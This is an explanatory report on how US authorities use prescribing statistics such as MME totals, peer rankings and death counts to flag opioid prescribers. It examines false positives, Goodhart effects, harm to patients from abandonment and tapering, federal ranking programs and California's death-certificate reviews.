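# Proxy Measures in Opioid Enforcement: Who Gets Flagged and What Happens to Patients

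## How opioid prescribing is policed, and what a proxy is

Opioids are a family of painkilling drugs that includes morphine, oxycodone and hydrocodone. Doctors in the United States prescribe them lawfully, and pharmacies filled about 143 million opioid prescriptions in 2020, according to the *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* by Dowell, Ragan and colleagues (2022), published by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Opioids can cause addiction, and too large a dose stops a person's breathing. Some legally made pills are also used or sold illegally, which officials call diversion.

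Federal and state authorities, drug wholesalers, pharmacies and software firms search prescription data for doctors, pharmacies and patients who may be involved in opioid misuse. They count doses, prescriptions, the miles between a patient's home and the pharmacy, and deaths among a doctor's patients. They use these figures as proxies for whether a doctor prescribed without a medical reason and whether anyone was harmed.

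Prescription opioids are harder to police than heroin. A police officer who finds a bag of heroin doesn't have to work out why it is there, but an investigator who finds that a clinic prescribed ten thousand oxycodone tablets has to work out which of them a doctor had good reason to prescribe. Cuéllar and Humphreys, in *The Political Economy of the Opioid Epidemic*, trace the crisis to a fourfold rise in opioid prescribing that began in the 1990s. They argue that although the government controlled these drugs closely on paper, the rules had loopholes and enforcement was lax for years, partly because the drugs had real medical uses and a large legal industry behind them. Prosecutors and regulators toughened later.

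### Long-term patients and the danger of stopping

Most of the patients in these cases are on long-term opioid therapy, which means taking opioids on most days for months or years, usually for chronic pain. About one American adult in five had chronic pain in 2019, and about one in fourteen had pain that limited life or work on most days. There is little evidence that opioids help over such long periods. Most placebo-controlled trials lasted less than six weeks, according to Dowell and colleagues, and the risk of overdose rises with the dose. The authorities therefore had good medical reasons to want less of this prescribing.

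Reducing opioids for a person who already takes them daily can cause withdrawal, because the body has adapted to the drug. This adaptation is called physical dependence. Withdrawal symptoms include pain, vomiting, diarrhea, sweating, sleeplessness and agitation. Dependence differs from addiction, which doctors diagnose as opioid use disorder and recognize by compulsive use despite harm. Nearly anyone who takes opioids daily for long enough becomes dependent, including patients who follow every instruction.

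A long-term patient also builds up tolerance, so a dose that would kill someone new to opioids has only a modest effect. Tolerance fades after the patient stops, so someone who then returns to the old dose, or buys a street drug of unknown strength to hold off withdrawal, may die. Careful doctors therefore reduce the dose in steps, which is called tapering, and adjust the pace to how the patient is doing.

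The CDC has acknowledged that insurers, pharmacies, legislators and doctors turned the voluntary advice in its earlier guideline, published in 2016, into fixed limits. Some doctors tapered patients quickly, stopped their opioids outright, or ended their care without arranging for anyone to continue it (patient abandonment). Dowell and colleagues write that such actions contributed to serious withdrawal, worse pain, psychological distress, overdose and suicidal behavior. They also call these actions inconsistent with the guideline. The text supports them, but that didn't help patients whose pharmacies had adopted its number without the qualifications.

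### A common scale for doses, and a database of prescriptions

Opioids differ in strength, so morphine milligram equivalents (MME) put their doses on one scale. A patient's MME is the daily dose multiplied by a conversion factor for the drug. Oxycodone has a factor of 1.5, so a patient who takes one 15-milligram tablet four times a day takes 60 milligrams, and 60 × 1.5 = 90 MME. A patient on hydrocodone, whose factor is 1, would have to take 90 milligrams to reach the same figure. Because the result is a single daily number for each patient, rule-makers can easily set a limit on it, such as the 90 MME that the 2016 guideline popularized.

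The scale is approximate because its factors are averages, and people absorb and break down opioids differently. The factors also change. The CDC raised the factor for hydromorphone, a strong opioid, from 4 in its 2016 table to 5 in its 2022 table. A patient who kept taking 20 milligrams a day went from 80 MME to 100, and any system with a cutoff between those figures would have begun to treat that patient as a new high-dose case.

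The data come largely from prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs), which are state databases of dispensed controlled drugs. When a pharmacy fills an opioid prescription, it reports the patient, prescriber, pharmacy, drug, strength, quantity, days' supply and date. Doctors can look up patients before prescribing to see whether other doctors are already prescribing to them. Regulators can use the same records to review a doctor's prescribing, as can police in many states under certain conditions. A program can use the reported fields to compute a daily MME, a count of prescribers per patient or a distance between addresses. It usually cannot determine why the patient needed the drug, because most records include no diagnosis and none include the examination.

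### Who can act against a doctor or a pharmacy

Federal regulations (*Title 21 CFR 1306*) require a doctor who prescribes opioids to have authority from the state where they practice and, with some exemptions, a federal registration. Different bodies control these two permissions, and either can end a doctor's opioid prescribing.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, registers doctors, pharmacies and wholesalers. It can move to revoke a registration through an administrative proceeding, and it can suspend one immediately if it finds an imminent danger to the public. State medical boards license doctors and can restrict, suspend or withdraw a license for substandard care, even if no one has committed a crime. State pharmacy boards do the same for pharmacists. Federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges that carry long prison terms and can sue for civil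 penalties.

Only prosecutors have to prove a case beyond reasonable doubt. A board inquiry or DEA proceeding requires less proof but can still close a practice, leaving its patients to find a new doctor at short notice. Wholesalers and pharmacy chains need no proof to refuse an order or a prescription.

### The legal test: purpose and knowledge

The central rule is *Purpose of issue of prescription*, section 1306.04 of Title 21 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A valid prescription for a controlled drug must have "a legitimate medical purpose", and the practitioner who writes it must be acting "in the usual course of his professional practice". Pharmacists carry a "corresponding responsibility", and one who knowingly fills a prescription that fails this test faces penalties along with the practitioner who wrote it. The rule doesn't specify any dose, number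 of patients or travel distance.

In 2022 the Supreme Court decided whether a doctor must have known that a prescription was unauthorized to be convicted under section 841 of the drug laws. That section makes it a crime to distribute a controlled drug knowingly or intentionally "except as authorized", and the regulation on medical purpose sets out when a prescription is authorized. Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, both licensed doctors, had stood trial under section 841, and the Court had to decide whether the word "knowingly" also applies to the exception. The government argued for a lighter burden on prosecutors, under which a jury would ask whether the doctor had made an objectively reasonable effort to practice medicine properly.

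In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard and vacated both appeals court judgments. Once a doctor produces some evidence of authorization, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescribing was unauthorized or intended it to be. Justice Breyer's majority opinion gave two reasons that also matter well beyond criminal trials. The regulation's wording is vague, so lawful and unlawful prescriptions can look much alike, and a strict requirement of guilty knowledge reduces "overdeterrence", the punishing of lawful conduct that is close to the line. The Court was not persuaded by the government's warning that bad doctors would escape conviction by claiming odd beliefs about what the law allowed.

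Prescribing data still matter after *Ruan* because a jury can infer knowledge from circumstances. A doctor who prescribed enormous doses to patients with no plausible need will struggle to look innocent. But Gluck notes in *Subjective intent of wrongdoing required to convict doctors* that the decision may make it difficult to prosecute some outliers, meaning doctors whose numbers are far from those of their peers. Evidence of the conduct alleged against Kahn carries weight, but that conduct would not appear in a PDMP. The accusations included selling prescriptions for cash and sometimes for firearms, examining nobody and falsifying the notes afterwards.

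The legal test is the doctor's purpose and knowledge, which prescription records don't show. A pain specialist who takes over a retired colleague's patients and a doctor who sells prescriptions can leave the same entries in the database. *Ruan* protects the specialist from a wrongful conviction, but because it governs criminal cases, it offers much less protection against a license inquiry, a warning letter or a pharmacy that stops filling the specialist's prescriptions.

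### Aims, proxies and flags

The aim of an enforcement system is what its owners want to find or reduce, such as illegitimate prescribing or overdose deaths. A proxy is a measurable quantity they use in place of the aim, such as total MME prescribed. A flag marks a person or business for possible scrutiny or action based on a rule or score, but it is not proof of wrongdoing.

Proxies are unavoidable, and most are informative to some degree. For example, a pill mill, a clinic that sells opioid prescriptions to nearly anyone who pays, does prescribe a lot of opioids. A false positive is a flag on someone who has not done, or will not suffer, what the flag is meant to detect. The useful measure of a flag is its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people for whom it is right, which depends heavily on how rare the wrongdoing or harm is.

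Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that 100 doctors in a group of 10,000 prescribe illegitimately, and that a rule catches 90 of them. Suppose that it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 doctors. The rule then flags 585 doctors, of whom 90 deserve it, and the positive predictive value is 90/585, or about 15%. In general, if *b* is the share of wrongdoers, *s* the share of wrongdoers whom the rule flags and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags, then

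positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Cutting *f* from 5% to 1% in the example raises the figure to about 48%, so the list still has more innocent doctors than guilty ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this rule catches nine in ten wrongdoers. A figure of 48% would be excellent if a flag only led someone to read the doctor's charts, but very poor if it led to the doctor's prescriptions being refused.

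Label bias is a different kind of error, which affects models that learn from past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels. If the labels differ systematically from what the model is meant to predict, the model learns that difference too. Arrest is the usual example, since it reflects where the police looked as well as who broke the law, and researchers have documented similar errors in health care software. Opioid records can cause the same error. Dowell and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who saw evidence of misuse were substantially more likely to stop opioids for Black patients than for White ones. A model that learned from records of "opioids stopped after misuse" would rate Black patients as riskier than White patients who had behaved identically. Its accuracy would still look fine when tested against the same records.

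### Goodhart's law and three ways a proxy fails

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People now cite Goodhart's law for almost any measurement that goes wrong, which blurs together three failures that need different remedies.

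Some proxies are poor measures even before anyone reacts to them. A ranking of doctors by total opioid dose, for example, will put pain and cancer specialists near the top because of the patients they see. A fairer comparison group or a better measure would help.

People may also change their behavior to satisfy the proxy without serving the aim. A pill mill owner who learns that investigators look for high daily doses can sell more prescriptions at lower doses. Goodhart described this failure, and a better measure fixes it only until the people under scrutiny learn what the new measure is.

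Pressure on a proxy also harms people whom nobody suspects. An honest doctor who worries about appearing on a list may cut a stable patient's dose or stop accepting pain patients. This is chilled prescribing, in which doctors prescribe less or refuse patients because they fear scrutiny, not for medical reasons. Cutting the dose improves the doctor's numbers but can send the patient into withdrawal. More accurate flags only partly reduce this harm, because doctors react to the prospect of being flagged, even if they never are. What the authorities do with a flag, and what doctors believe they do, matters at least as much as the flag's accuracy.

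### How overdose deaths came apart from prescribing

A proxy can also become outdated as conditions change. The CDC describes the rise in American opioid deaths as three waves. Deaths from prescription opioids began to climb around 1999, and deaths from heroin began to climb fast in 2010. The third wave began in 2013, driven by illegally made fentanyl, a far more potent synthetic opioid.

During the first wave, prescribing was a reasonable guide to deaths. Between 1999 and 2010, opioid prescribing rose fourfold and deaths involving prescription opioids rose about as much, according to Dowell and colleagues. After that, prescribing and deaths stopped rising together. The table compares the number of opioid prescriptions per 100 people with deaths involving any opioid. The prescription rates come from the CDC's older *U.S. Opioid Dispensing Rate Maps* and its current *Opioid Dispensing Rate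 Maps* (2024). The death counts come from the National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Overdose Death Rates* and, for 2024, from *Opioid Overdose Deaths* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group.

| Year | Opioid prescriptions per 100 people | Deaths involving any opioid |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 81.2 | 21,088 |
| 2017 | 59.0 | 47,600 |
| 2024 | 35.4 | 54,045 |

Prescribing fell by more than half while deaths rose to over two and a half times their earlier level, even after a steep drop in 2024 from 79,358 deaths in 2023. Fentanyl explains most of the rise in deaths. The CDC's *Drug Overdoses* reports that 47,735 of the 2024 opioid deaths involved synthetic opioids other than methadone, a category made up mostly of illegal fentanyl, and 7,989 involved natural and semisynthetic opioids such as oxycodone and morphine. One death can count in both groups.

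Defenders of tighter prescribing can fairly object that it should be judged by deaths from prescription-type drugs rather than total deaths, but that record is mixed too. *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2003–2023* (Garnett and Miniño, 2024) found no significant trend in the death rate from natural and semisynthetic opioids between 2010 and 2021, although prescribing fell sharply in those years. The rate has since dropped, from 3.5 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 2.3 in 2024 (CDC, *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024*, 2026). Better toxicology may have hidden an earlier decline, because the share of overdose deaths with certificates identifying the drugs involved rose from under 80% in 2013 to 96% in 2023. These counts also don't show whether the people who died got their pills from their own doctors.

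Overdose deaths are still falling, though more slowly. The CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) estimates that there were 69,973 drug overdose deaths in 2025, of which 44,564 involved opioids. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) puts the total for the year to March 2026 at nearly 68,000, about 9,500 fewer than the year before. Deaths still rose in 430 counties. Parts of the West have done badly, and the CDC's *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (2026) points to a shift there from counterfeit pills to powdered fentanyl, which is generally stronger.

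The CDC lists wider access to naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses), more addiction treatment and changes in the illegal supply as possible reasons for the national decline in overdose deaths. It has not measured how much each contributed. It also says that prescription opioids still contribute to deaths but are no longer a primary driver of overdose. If an agency ranked doctors by dose in 2026 and judged its success by total overdose deaths, it would mostly be measuring changes in the illegal fentanyl market.

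## Federal ranking of opioid prescribers

In August 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions said at the police academy in Columbus, Ohio, that the Justice Department would search prescription data for doctors and pharmacies that were feeding the opioid epidemic. Prescribing had already been falling for years, and Sessions said in the same speech that dealers were lacing heroin and cocaine with fentanyl. The new program could target only the part of the opioid supply that began with a prescription.

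According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Sessions Announces Opioid Fraud and Abuse Detection Unit*, the unit was a pilot in which analysts would look for suspects in the data and twelve experienced federal prosecutors would spend three-year terms working only on health care fraud involving prescription opioids. The prosecutors would work in twelve court districts from California to Maryland, many of them in or near Appalachia.

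### What the analysts would measure

Sessions said the data could reveal which doctors prescribed opioids far more often than their peers, the average age of the patients who got the drugs, and the number of each doctor's patients who had died within 60 days of getting a prescription for one. He said it could also show which pharmacies sold unusually large amounts of opioids and where in the country the problem was concentrated. He gave no thresholds or weights and did not explain who would count as a doctor's peers.

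The count of deaths looks closest to the aim because it concerns harm. But as Sessions worded it, it covers deaths from any cause, and almost every patient of a hospice doctor dies within 60 days of an opioid prescription. Analysts can fix that by leaving out hospice patients or counting only overdoses, and the department may well have done so. The 60-day window is harder to fix. A frail patient's death can count against a doctor for as long as the prescriptions continue, but for only 60 days after they stop, so a doctor can limit that risk by dropping the patient. If the patient then turns to street fentanyl and dies 90 days after the last prescription, the death counts against nobody. The measure can therefore reward doctors for abandoning patients, which the CDC has since linked to overdose and suicidal behavior.

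The peer group is also a problem, because it is hard to identify a pain specialist's peers. Goldenbaum, Christopher and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians Charged with Opioid-Analgesic Prescribing Offenses*, needed to count American pain specialists. The American Medical Association counted 135 in 2003, although medical boards had issued more than 3,000 pain certificates between 1995 and 2004. They eventually used an estimate of 9,371, extrapolated from Ohio. If a database lists a pain doctor as an anesthesiologist or a family physician, a peer comparison will make an ordinary pain practice look alarming.

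Qlarant, a Maryland contractor that looks for fraud in government health programs, offered more indicators when it pitched its services to the DEA in 2018. Its *Don't Get Lost in a Sea of Data* lists the number of Schedule II prescriptions, pill counts, the distance a patient drives and the number of prescriptions a doctor writes each month, among others. Schedule II, the federal category for medicines with a high potential for abuse, includes oxycodone and hydrocodone but also the stimulants that psychiatrists prescribe for attention disorders, so a raw count mixes two very different kinds of practice. A year later, Qlarant's *In a War Where Evidence is Ammunition* added daily doses above 90 MME, patients with several prescribers, drugs with a high street value, and opioids taken together with benzodiazepines (sedatives that make an opioid overdose more likely).

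### From a flag to a charge

Qlarant illustrated the process with "Dr. John Doe", a composite of real cases. A data model flagged Doe for distributing excessive amounts of opioids. Many of his patients traveled long distances to see him, and a high percentage of them overdosed. Law enforcement opened an investigation, and Qlarant's clinicians reviewed his prescribing in detail. They found that he routinely prescribed more than 1,000 MME a day and gave patients without cancer an opioid restricted to cancer patients. The drug's manufacturer was paying him, and he opened a pharmacy that sold almost nothing but that drug. Qlarant's analysts and clinicians testified at the trial, the jury convicted him on every count, and the judge sentenced him to more than 20 years.

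Doe was flagged because of distance and overdoses. The evidence of guilt came later, from a review of the charts and finances, which confirmed that the flag was right in this case.

Agents usually search a flagged prescriber's practice before anyone reviews the charts. Qlarant offered to accompany DEA agents when they served a warrant, copy the practice's electronic records on the spot, and scan the charts of patients it had already picked out by analyzing PDMP data. In *The DEA would come in and destroy you*, doctors in West Virginia describe investigations in which agents confiscated records and offices closed, and say that other doctors quickly heard about them.

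Expert review is supposed to catch mistaken flags, but it may not be independent of the analysis that produced them. If reviewers read only the charts that the analysis selected, they see the patients with the worst numbers and learn little about the rest of the practice. Prosecutors can fairly reply that each criminal count concerns particular prescriptions, so they don't have to show at trial that the whole practice was corrupt. But a random sample of charts would be much more informative for the earlier decision about whether to pursue the doctor.

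Qlarant offered data analysis, clinical review and courtroom testimony as one package and advertised its record of helping law enforcement win convictions. It advised prosecutors to choose analysts with "a proven track record of supporting cases through conviction". Choosing analysts this way gives them an incentive to support prosecutions, since clearing doctors would not build such a record.

Little is known about whether defendants get to see how the government picked them. Sessions gave no formula for the ranking, and none seems to have become public since. Federal rules of criminal procedure let the defense inspect documents that prosecutors plan to use at trial or that are material to preparing the defense, and the Constitution requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favors the accused. Charts and expert reports clearly fall under those duties. A ranking that only prompted the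 investigation may not, because the jury decides whether particular prescriptions were unauthorized and whether the doctor knew it. Doctors who are investigated but never charged have no trial at which to request the ranking. There seems to be no public tally of how often defendants have asked for the rankings or how judges have ruled.

### How many of the flags were right

Calculating the positive predictive value of these rankings requires knowing how many doctors the analysts flagged and what investigators concluded about each one. The Justice Department does not appear to have published either for the 2017 unit. The best public count comes from a DEA operation a few months later.

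For 45 days in February and March 2018, the DEA searched for prescribers and pharmacies that had dispensed disproportionately large amounts of drugs. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, it analyzed 80 million transaction reports from manufacturers and distributors, along with reports of suspicious orders and thefts. It sent 366 leads to field offices, which opened active investigations into 188 of them. WKYU, a Kentucky public radio station, reported 28 arrests, 54 other enforcement actions such as search warrants, and 283 administrative actions ranging from scheduled inspections to immediate revocations. The Department of Justice's *DEA Surge in Drug Diversion Investigations Leads to 28 Arrests* also lists 147 revoked registrations in its headline.

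That is about one arrest for every 13 leads, or 8%. This is not the positive predictive value, because the DEA expected more cases to follow, one lead can produce several arrests, and a pharmacy can deserve to lose its registration even if nobody there committed a provable crime. The bigger gap is the 178 leads that had not become active investigations. Some of those doctors and pharmacies may have had a good explanation, and others may not have been investigated yet. The published numbers don't distinguish the two.

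Many cases end without a hearing because the registrant surrenders the registration. When federal officials announced charges against 60 people in April 2019, 31 of them doctors, the DEA also reported its administrative totals since July 2017. It had issued 31 immediate suspension orders and 129 orders to show cause, the formal notices that open a revocation case, and had received 1,386 surrenders "for cause", nearly nine for every formal order. Some doctors probably surrendered under pressure. But Goldenbaum and colleagues explain that such surrenders generally follow a criminal conviction or the loss of a state license, when the registration is already useless to the doctor.

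Much more is known about doctors who were formally charged. Goldenbaum and colleagues searched court records, board databases and news reports, and identified 725 doctors who had faced criminal or administrative cases over opioid prescribing between 1998 and 2006, or about one practicing doctor in 954. Of the doctors prosecuted in criminal court, 90.6% pleaded guilty or were found guilty on at least one count. Of the 335 criminal cases, 7.5% ended in dismissal or diversion before trial.

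Those figures often reassure people who defend enforcement, and they are somewhat reassuring, because few doctors faced charges and most of those who did were guilty of something. But prosecutors choose which cases to bring, so the conviction rate among charged doctors can be high at almost any error rate among flagged ones. Goldenbaum and colleagues had "little doubt" that investigators looked at far more doctors than they charged, but could not find out how many. Their data also end more than a decade before the 2017 unit was created.

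They concluded that there was little objective basis for thinking that the authorities had singled out pain specialists, who made up only 3.5% of the 725. Their own estimates weaken this conclusion, since 2.3 of every 1,000 pain specialists faced a case over the nine years, compared with about 1 in 1,000 doctors overall. Family doctors had a higher rate still, at 3.3 per 1,000. The comparison doesn't show unfair treatment either, because many doctors in the overall figure rarely prescribe opioids. A rate per patient treated with opioids would settle the question, but nobody calculated one. Several members of the team disclosed that they had taken consulting or speaking fees from opioid makers.

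Two later studies would also miss any doctor whom investigators cleared without publicity. Chen, Blumenthal and Jena (2018), in *Characteristics of Physicians Excluded From US Medicare and State Public Insurance Programs*, found that exclusions for fraud, health crimes or unlawful prescribing grew by 20% a year from 2007 to 2017, until they covered about 0.3% of American physicians. Berman and Li (2020), in *Characteristics of criminal cases against physicians charged with opioid-related offenses*, collected news reports on doctors arrested, indicted or charged between 1995 and 2019.

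### Two practices with the same numbers

Suppose that one practice belongs to a pain specialist who accepts patients other clinics have dropped, and that the owner of another sells prescriptions. If each prescribes opioids to 200 patients a month, at an average of 120 MME a day per patient, each accounts for 24,000 MME a day. A ranking by total MME would not distinguish them.

| Figure, identical for both | Explanation at the specialist's practice | Explanation at the seller's practice |
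|---|---|---|
| 200 opioid patients a month | Clinics that stopped treating pain sent them | A broker recruits them and pays for their visits |
| 120 MME a day on average | Patients have built up tolerance over years | Strong tablets fetch more on the street |
| 40-mile average journey | No nearer doctor will accept them | No nearer doctor will sell to them |
| Two deaths within 60 days of a prescription in the past year | Lung cancer and heart failure | Two overdoses |

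A ranking based on the four figures puts the two practices next to each other. An investigator could easily tell them apart after a day with the charts, because the seller's notes would be missing or identical for every patient.

Better data would also help distinguish the practices. The broker's patients may arrive on the same day and fill their prescriptions at the same pharmacy, and Qlarant's 2018 pitch included a search for "crew chief" schemes, in which an organizer sends groups of people to collect pills. Cause of death would also separate the practices. But an honest doctor with difficult patients most resembles a dishonest one on volume and distance, the measures that are easiest to obtain.

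### Why a ranking always has a top group

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a district has ten doctors who prescribe opioids long-term, always at 100 MME a day per patient. Three of them have 80 patients each, a pain specialist has 60, and the other six have 40 each. The specialist ranks fourth. Then the three busiest doctors stop prescribing opioids, perhaps because prosecutors have sent one of them a warning letter. The specialist takes on half of their 240 patients, and the other half find no one to prescribe for them.

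The specialist now has 180 patients and ranks first by a wide margin, but has not raised any patient's dose. The specialist used to prescribe 1.1 times the average of the other nine doctors and now prescribes 6.75 times their average, or 4.5 times if analysts leave out the three who quit. Total prescribing in the district has fallen by 22%, from 54,000 MME a day to 42,000, and 120 patients have no prescriber. An analyst who knew only the totals could reasonably report that enforcement was working and that one outlier remained, responsible for 43% of the district's opioids. If agents then closed that practice, another 180 people would lose their doctor at once.

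This happens because a peer ranking measures each doctor against the others, so a doctor's rank can change when the others change their prescribing. The list can also never be empty, because the top 1% of 10,000 prescribers is always 100 people, however many of them are criminals.

Statistical cutoffs don't escape the problem. A common method is to calculate how many standard deviations a doctor lies above the average:

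*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *x* is the doctor's prescribing, *m* is the group's average and *s* is its standard deviation, a measure of how much prescribing varies within the group. If every doctor in the country halved their prescribing, *x*, *m* and *s* would all halve, so every *z* would stay the same and the same doctors would be outliers. Qlarant recommended a supervisory review so that law enforcement would pursue "only statistically significant outcomes". Requiring statistical significance guards against random fluctuation, but it can still flag a cancer doctor, who has a good reason to prescribe significantly more than average.

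A ranking also becomes less accurate as prosecutors remove the sellers it identifies. Suppose that 60 of the 100 top-ranked doctors sell prescriptions, and that prosecutors put all 60 out of business. Next year's list has 100 names again, and the 60 new ones come from lower in the ranking, where sellers are rarer. If only ten of the 100 are now sellers, the positive predictive value has dropped from 60% to 10%, although the method is the same. Convictions from a program's early years are therefore weak evidence about the doctors it flags later. A fixed criterion, such as routine doses above 1,000 MME, avoids this problem because it can eventually flag no one.

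### The case for ranking anyway

The people best placed to report a pill mill usually don't want to. Someone who buys a prescription to resell the tablets benefits from the clinic, and a patient with an addiction may fear losing the supply. Fraud investigators can often wait for a victim to complain, but complaints about pill mills are likely to come late, perhaps from a family after a death. In his 2017 speech, Sessions urged police officers to ask everyone they arrested with illegally obtained prescription drugs where they got them, and he credited this method with finding the two biggest sources in Mobile, Alabama. The method is good, but it depends on arrests and on people's willingness to talk.

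Pill mills are also rare, so searching at random finds few of them. If one doctor in 1,000 sells prescriptions, an investigator who visits 1,000 doctors at random should expect to find one seller. If 10% of the doctors on a ranked list of 1,000 are sellers, the same number of visits would find 100. How much this harms the other 900 depends on what happens after a doctor is flagged.

Some cases involve millions of pills. In 2025, federal prosecutors charged five people associated with one Texas pharmacy with unlawfully distributing more than 3 million opioid pills, which street-level dealers then sold, according to Alaska Native News' *Prescription Opioid Trafficking*. Over three years, the federal strike force for Appalachia charged 111 defendants who had together issued prescriptions for over 115 million pills, according to figures republished by NADDI, an association of drug diversion investigators.

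Doses per patient and methods of payment identify pill mills more reliably than total volume does. The Appalachian figure works out to about a million pills per defendant, but a legitimate practice with 200 patients who each take four tablets a day prescribes 292,000 tablets a year and would pass a million in about three and a half years. Sessions also cited the guilty plea of a doctor from Portsmouth, Ohio. Her pain clinic saw more than 20 patients a day, which is a normal workload, but each patient paid at least $200 in cash, which is very unusual.

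Ranking is a sensible way to decide whose records to read first. Its critics have a strong case when the rank itself is treated as evidence, or when the first contact with a flagged doctor is a raid.

### Larger data sets since 2025

The Justice Department has since applied this approach to health care fraud in general. Its Data Fusion Center, announced in 2025, brings together analysts from the department, the FBI, the health department's inspector general and other agencies. Every year the department also announces a "takedown", a large batch of health care fraud charges. The 2025 takedown set a record, largely because of a medical supply fraud of more than $10 billion. In the June 2026 takedown, the government charged 455 defendants over more than $6.5 billion in alleged fraud, according to the Department of Labor OIG's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged*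 (2026). Opioids were a small part of the 2026 takedown. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *DOJ's 2026 Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026), counts 36 defendants in cases of alleged opioid and controlled-drug diversion, 28 of them licensed medical professionals.

On the same day, the department announced three data-sharing agreements, according to *Enhanced AI, Data-Sharing Measures Reinforce DOJ Focus on Data-Driven Healthcare Fraud Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programs, will let prosecutors' analysts run AI tools directly on its claims data. The Department of Homeland Security will supply travel records, which may show that a provider was away at the time of a billed service. The Federal Trade Commission will add consumer complaints about telemarketing and telemedicine. Morgan Lewis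 expects more investigations to begin with an anomaly in the data and fewer with a whistleblower.

For opioid cases, claims data have one clear advantage over PDMP records, because claims include a diagnosis. An analyst could see, for example, that most of a high-ranking doctor's patients have cancer. But the doctor under suspicion supplies the diagnosis and can invent it. Also, a clinic that takes only cash for visits files no claims for them.

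Several of the 2026 cases relied on a better signal than a rank. According to Wiley Rein, prosecutors alleged that adult day care providers billed New York's Medicaid program for hundreds of people a day at facilities that could lawfully hold 30. A medical director allegedly approved large sets of heart-test images within seconds. Analysts compared these claims with a physical or legal limit, so what other providers did was irrelevant. Honest providers should almost never fail such a check except through clerical error, and the check may flag no one. An opioid equivalent would be a doctor who supposedly examined 150 patients in one day, or who prescribed while abroad to patients recorded as present in the office.

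The hospice cases in the same takedown are a reason to be cautious about ranks. Prosecutors alleged that hospice billing had been designed to manipulate outlier metrics so that the fraud would not stand out. Medicare pays for hospice care by the day, and a hospice that enrolls people who are not dying will have suspiciously long stays. If it also enrolls many patients for very short stays, its average looks normal. The owner of a pill mill could similarly divide the prescriptions among three part-time doctors, so that each would have only a third of the total. Honest specialists have no reason to disguise their prescribing, so when criminals learn to evade a metric, a larger share of the doctors ranked at the top are honest.

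Remote prescribing will be the next source of data. Since March 2020, temporary rules have let doctors prescribe controlled drugs by video to patients they have never met in person. The DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, makes this permanent for doctors who obtain a special registration. These doctors must check the PDMPs of several states, including the patient's and their own. Pharmacies must report data on these prescriptions from January 2028, and prescribers from January 2032. The DEA (2026) presents the checks and reports as safeguards against diversion that preserve legitimate care.

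The DEA also dropped a crude proxy from its final rule. Kuntz (2026) reports in *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* that the 2025 proposal would have capped telemedicine at half of a doctor's Schedule II prescriptions. The cap would have fallen hardest on doctors whose patients are too ill or live too far away to travel. Telemedicine prescribing of Schedule II drugs is still limited to seven specialties, including hospice, palliative care and oncology.

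Remote prescribing also makes one of Qlarant's original indicators, the distance between doctor and patient, less reliable. A palliative care doctor who treats dying patients by video across three states will appear in the records with patients hundreds of miles away, although none of them traveled. From January 2028, remote prescriptions must carry additional details, which should help analysts identify them. In records from the nearly eight years before that, a long distance may mean only that the appointment was by video.

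## California's Death Certificate Project and federal warning letters

The federal analysts started from prescriptions and looked for signs of harm among the doctors who wrote the most, while the Medical Board of California started from deaths. In 2015 the board, which licenses and disciplines about 140,000 doctors, collected the death certificates of people who had died of opioid overdoses and searched for the doctors who had prescribed to them. It called this the Death Certificate Project and later renamed it the Prescription Review Program.

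The project grew out of a failed bill, as Kimberly Kirchmeyer, then director of the Medical Board of California, recounted on the board's podcast, *Medical Board Chat*. In 2013, a state senator proposed that coroners report every death from prescription drugs, but the bill was vetoed because it gave coroners more work without funding it. Legislative staff then pointed out that death certificates are public, so the board could ask the state health department for them.

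### From 2,694 deaths to 66 accused doctors

Board staff looked up each dead person in CURES, California's PDMP. A medical expert read the person's prescription history and named any prescriber whose choices looked inappropriate. The board then opened a case and requested the medical records and a written summary of care from the doctor. A second expert read these and decided whether to recommend a formal investigation, in which state investigators interviewed the doctor. A third expert, who would have to testify if the case proceeded, judged whether the doctor had broken the state's medical practice law. If this expert found a violation, the board referred the case to the Attorney General's office for an accusation, the public document that charges a doctor with misconduct.

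The early counts come from a MedPage Today article that the blog Awesome Capital (2018) reposted, and the later ones from the Medical Board of California's *Update on the Prescription Review Program* (2020).

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid deaths reviewed, 2012 and 2013 | 2,694 | |
| Deaths with a match in CURES | 2,256 | 84% of deaths |
| Prescribers selected for investigation | 522 | 23 per 100 matched deaths |
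| Physicians with a case, by the board's later count | 471 | |
| Physicians formally accused by October 2020 | 66 | 14% of those physicians |
| Physicians disciplined by October 2020 | about 50 | 11% of those physicians |

The 522 included 72 nurse practitioners, physician assistants and osteopathic physicians, whom other state boards regulate. Unless the database was incomplete, the 438 people without a match, about one in six of those who died, had not filled a prescription for a controlled drug in the three years before their opioid deaths.

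The project's yield depends heavily on when one measures it. By early 2019 the board had accused 23 physicians, about 5% of the 450 it was then investigating, and critics could fairly ask what the other 95% had done wrong. The number accused reached 64 by September 2019 and 66 a year later. Cases took years, as they probably did for many of the DEA's unresolved leads from 2018.

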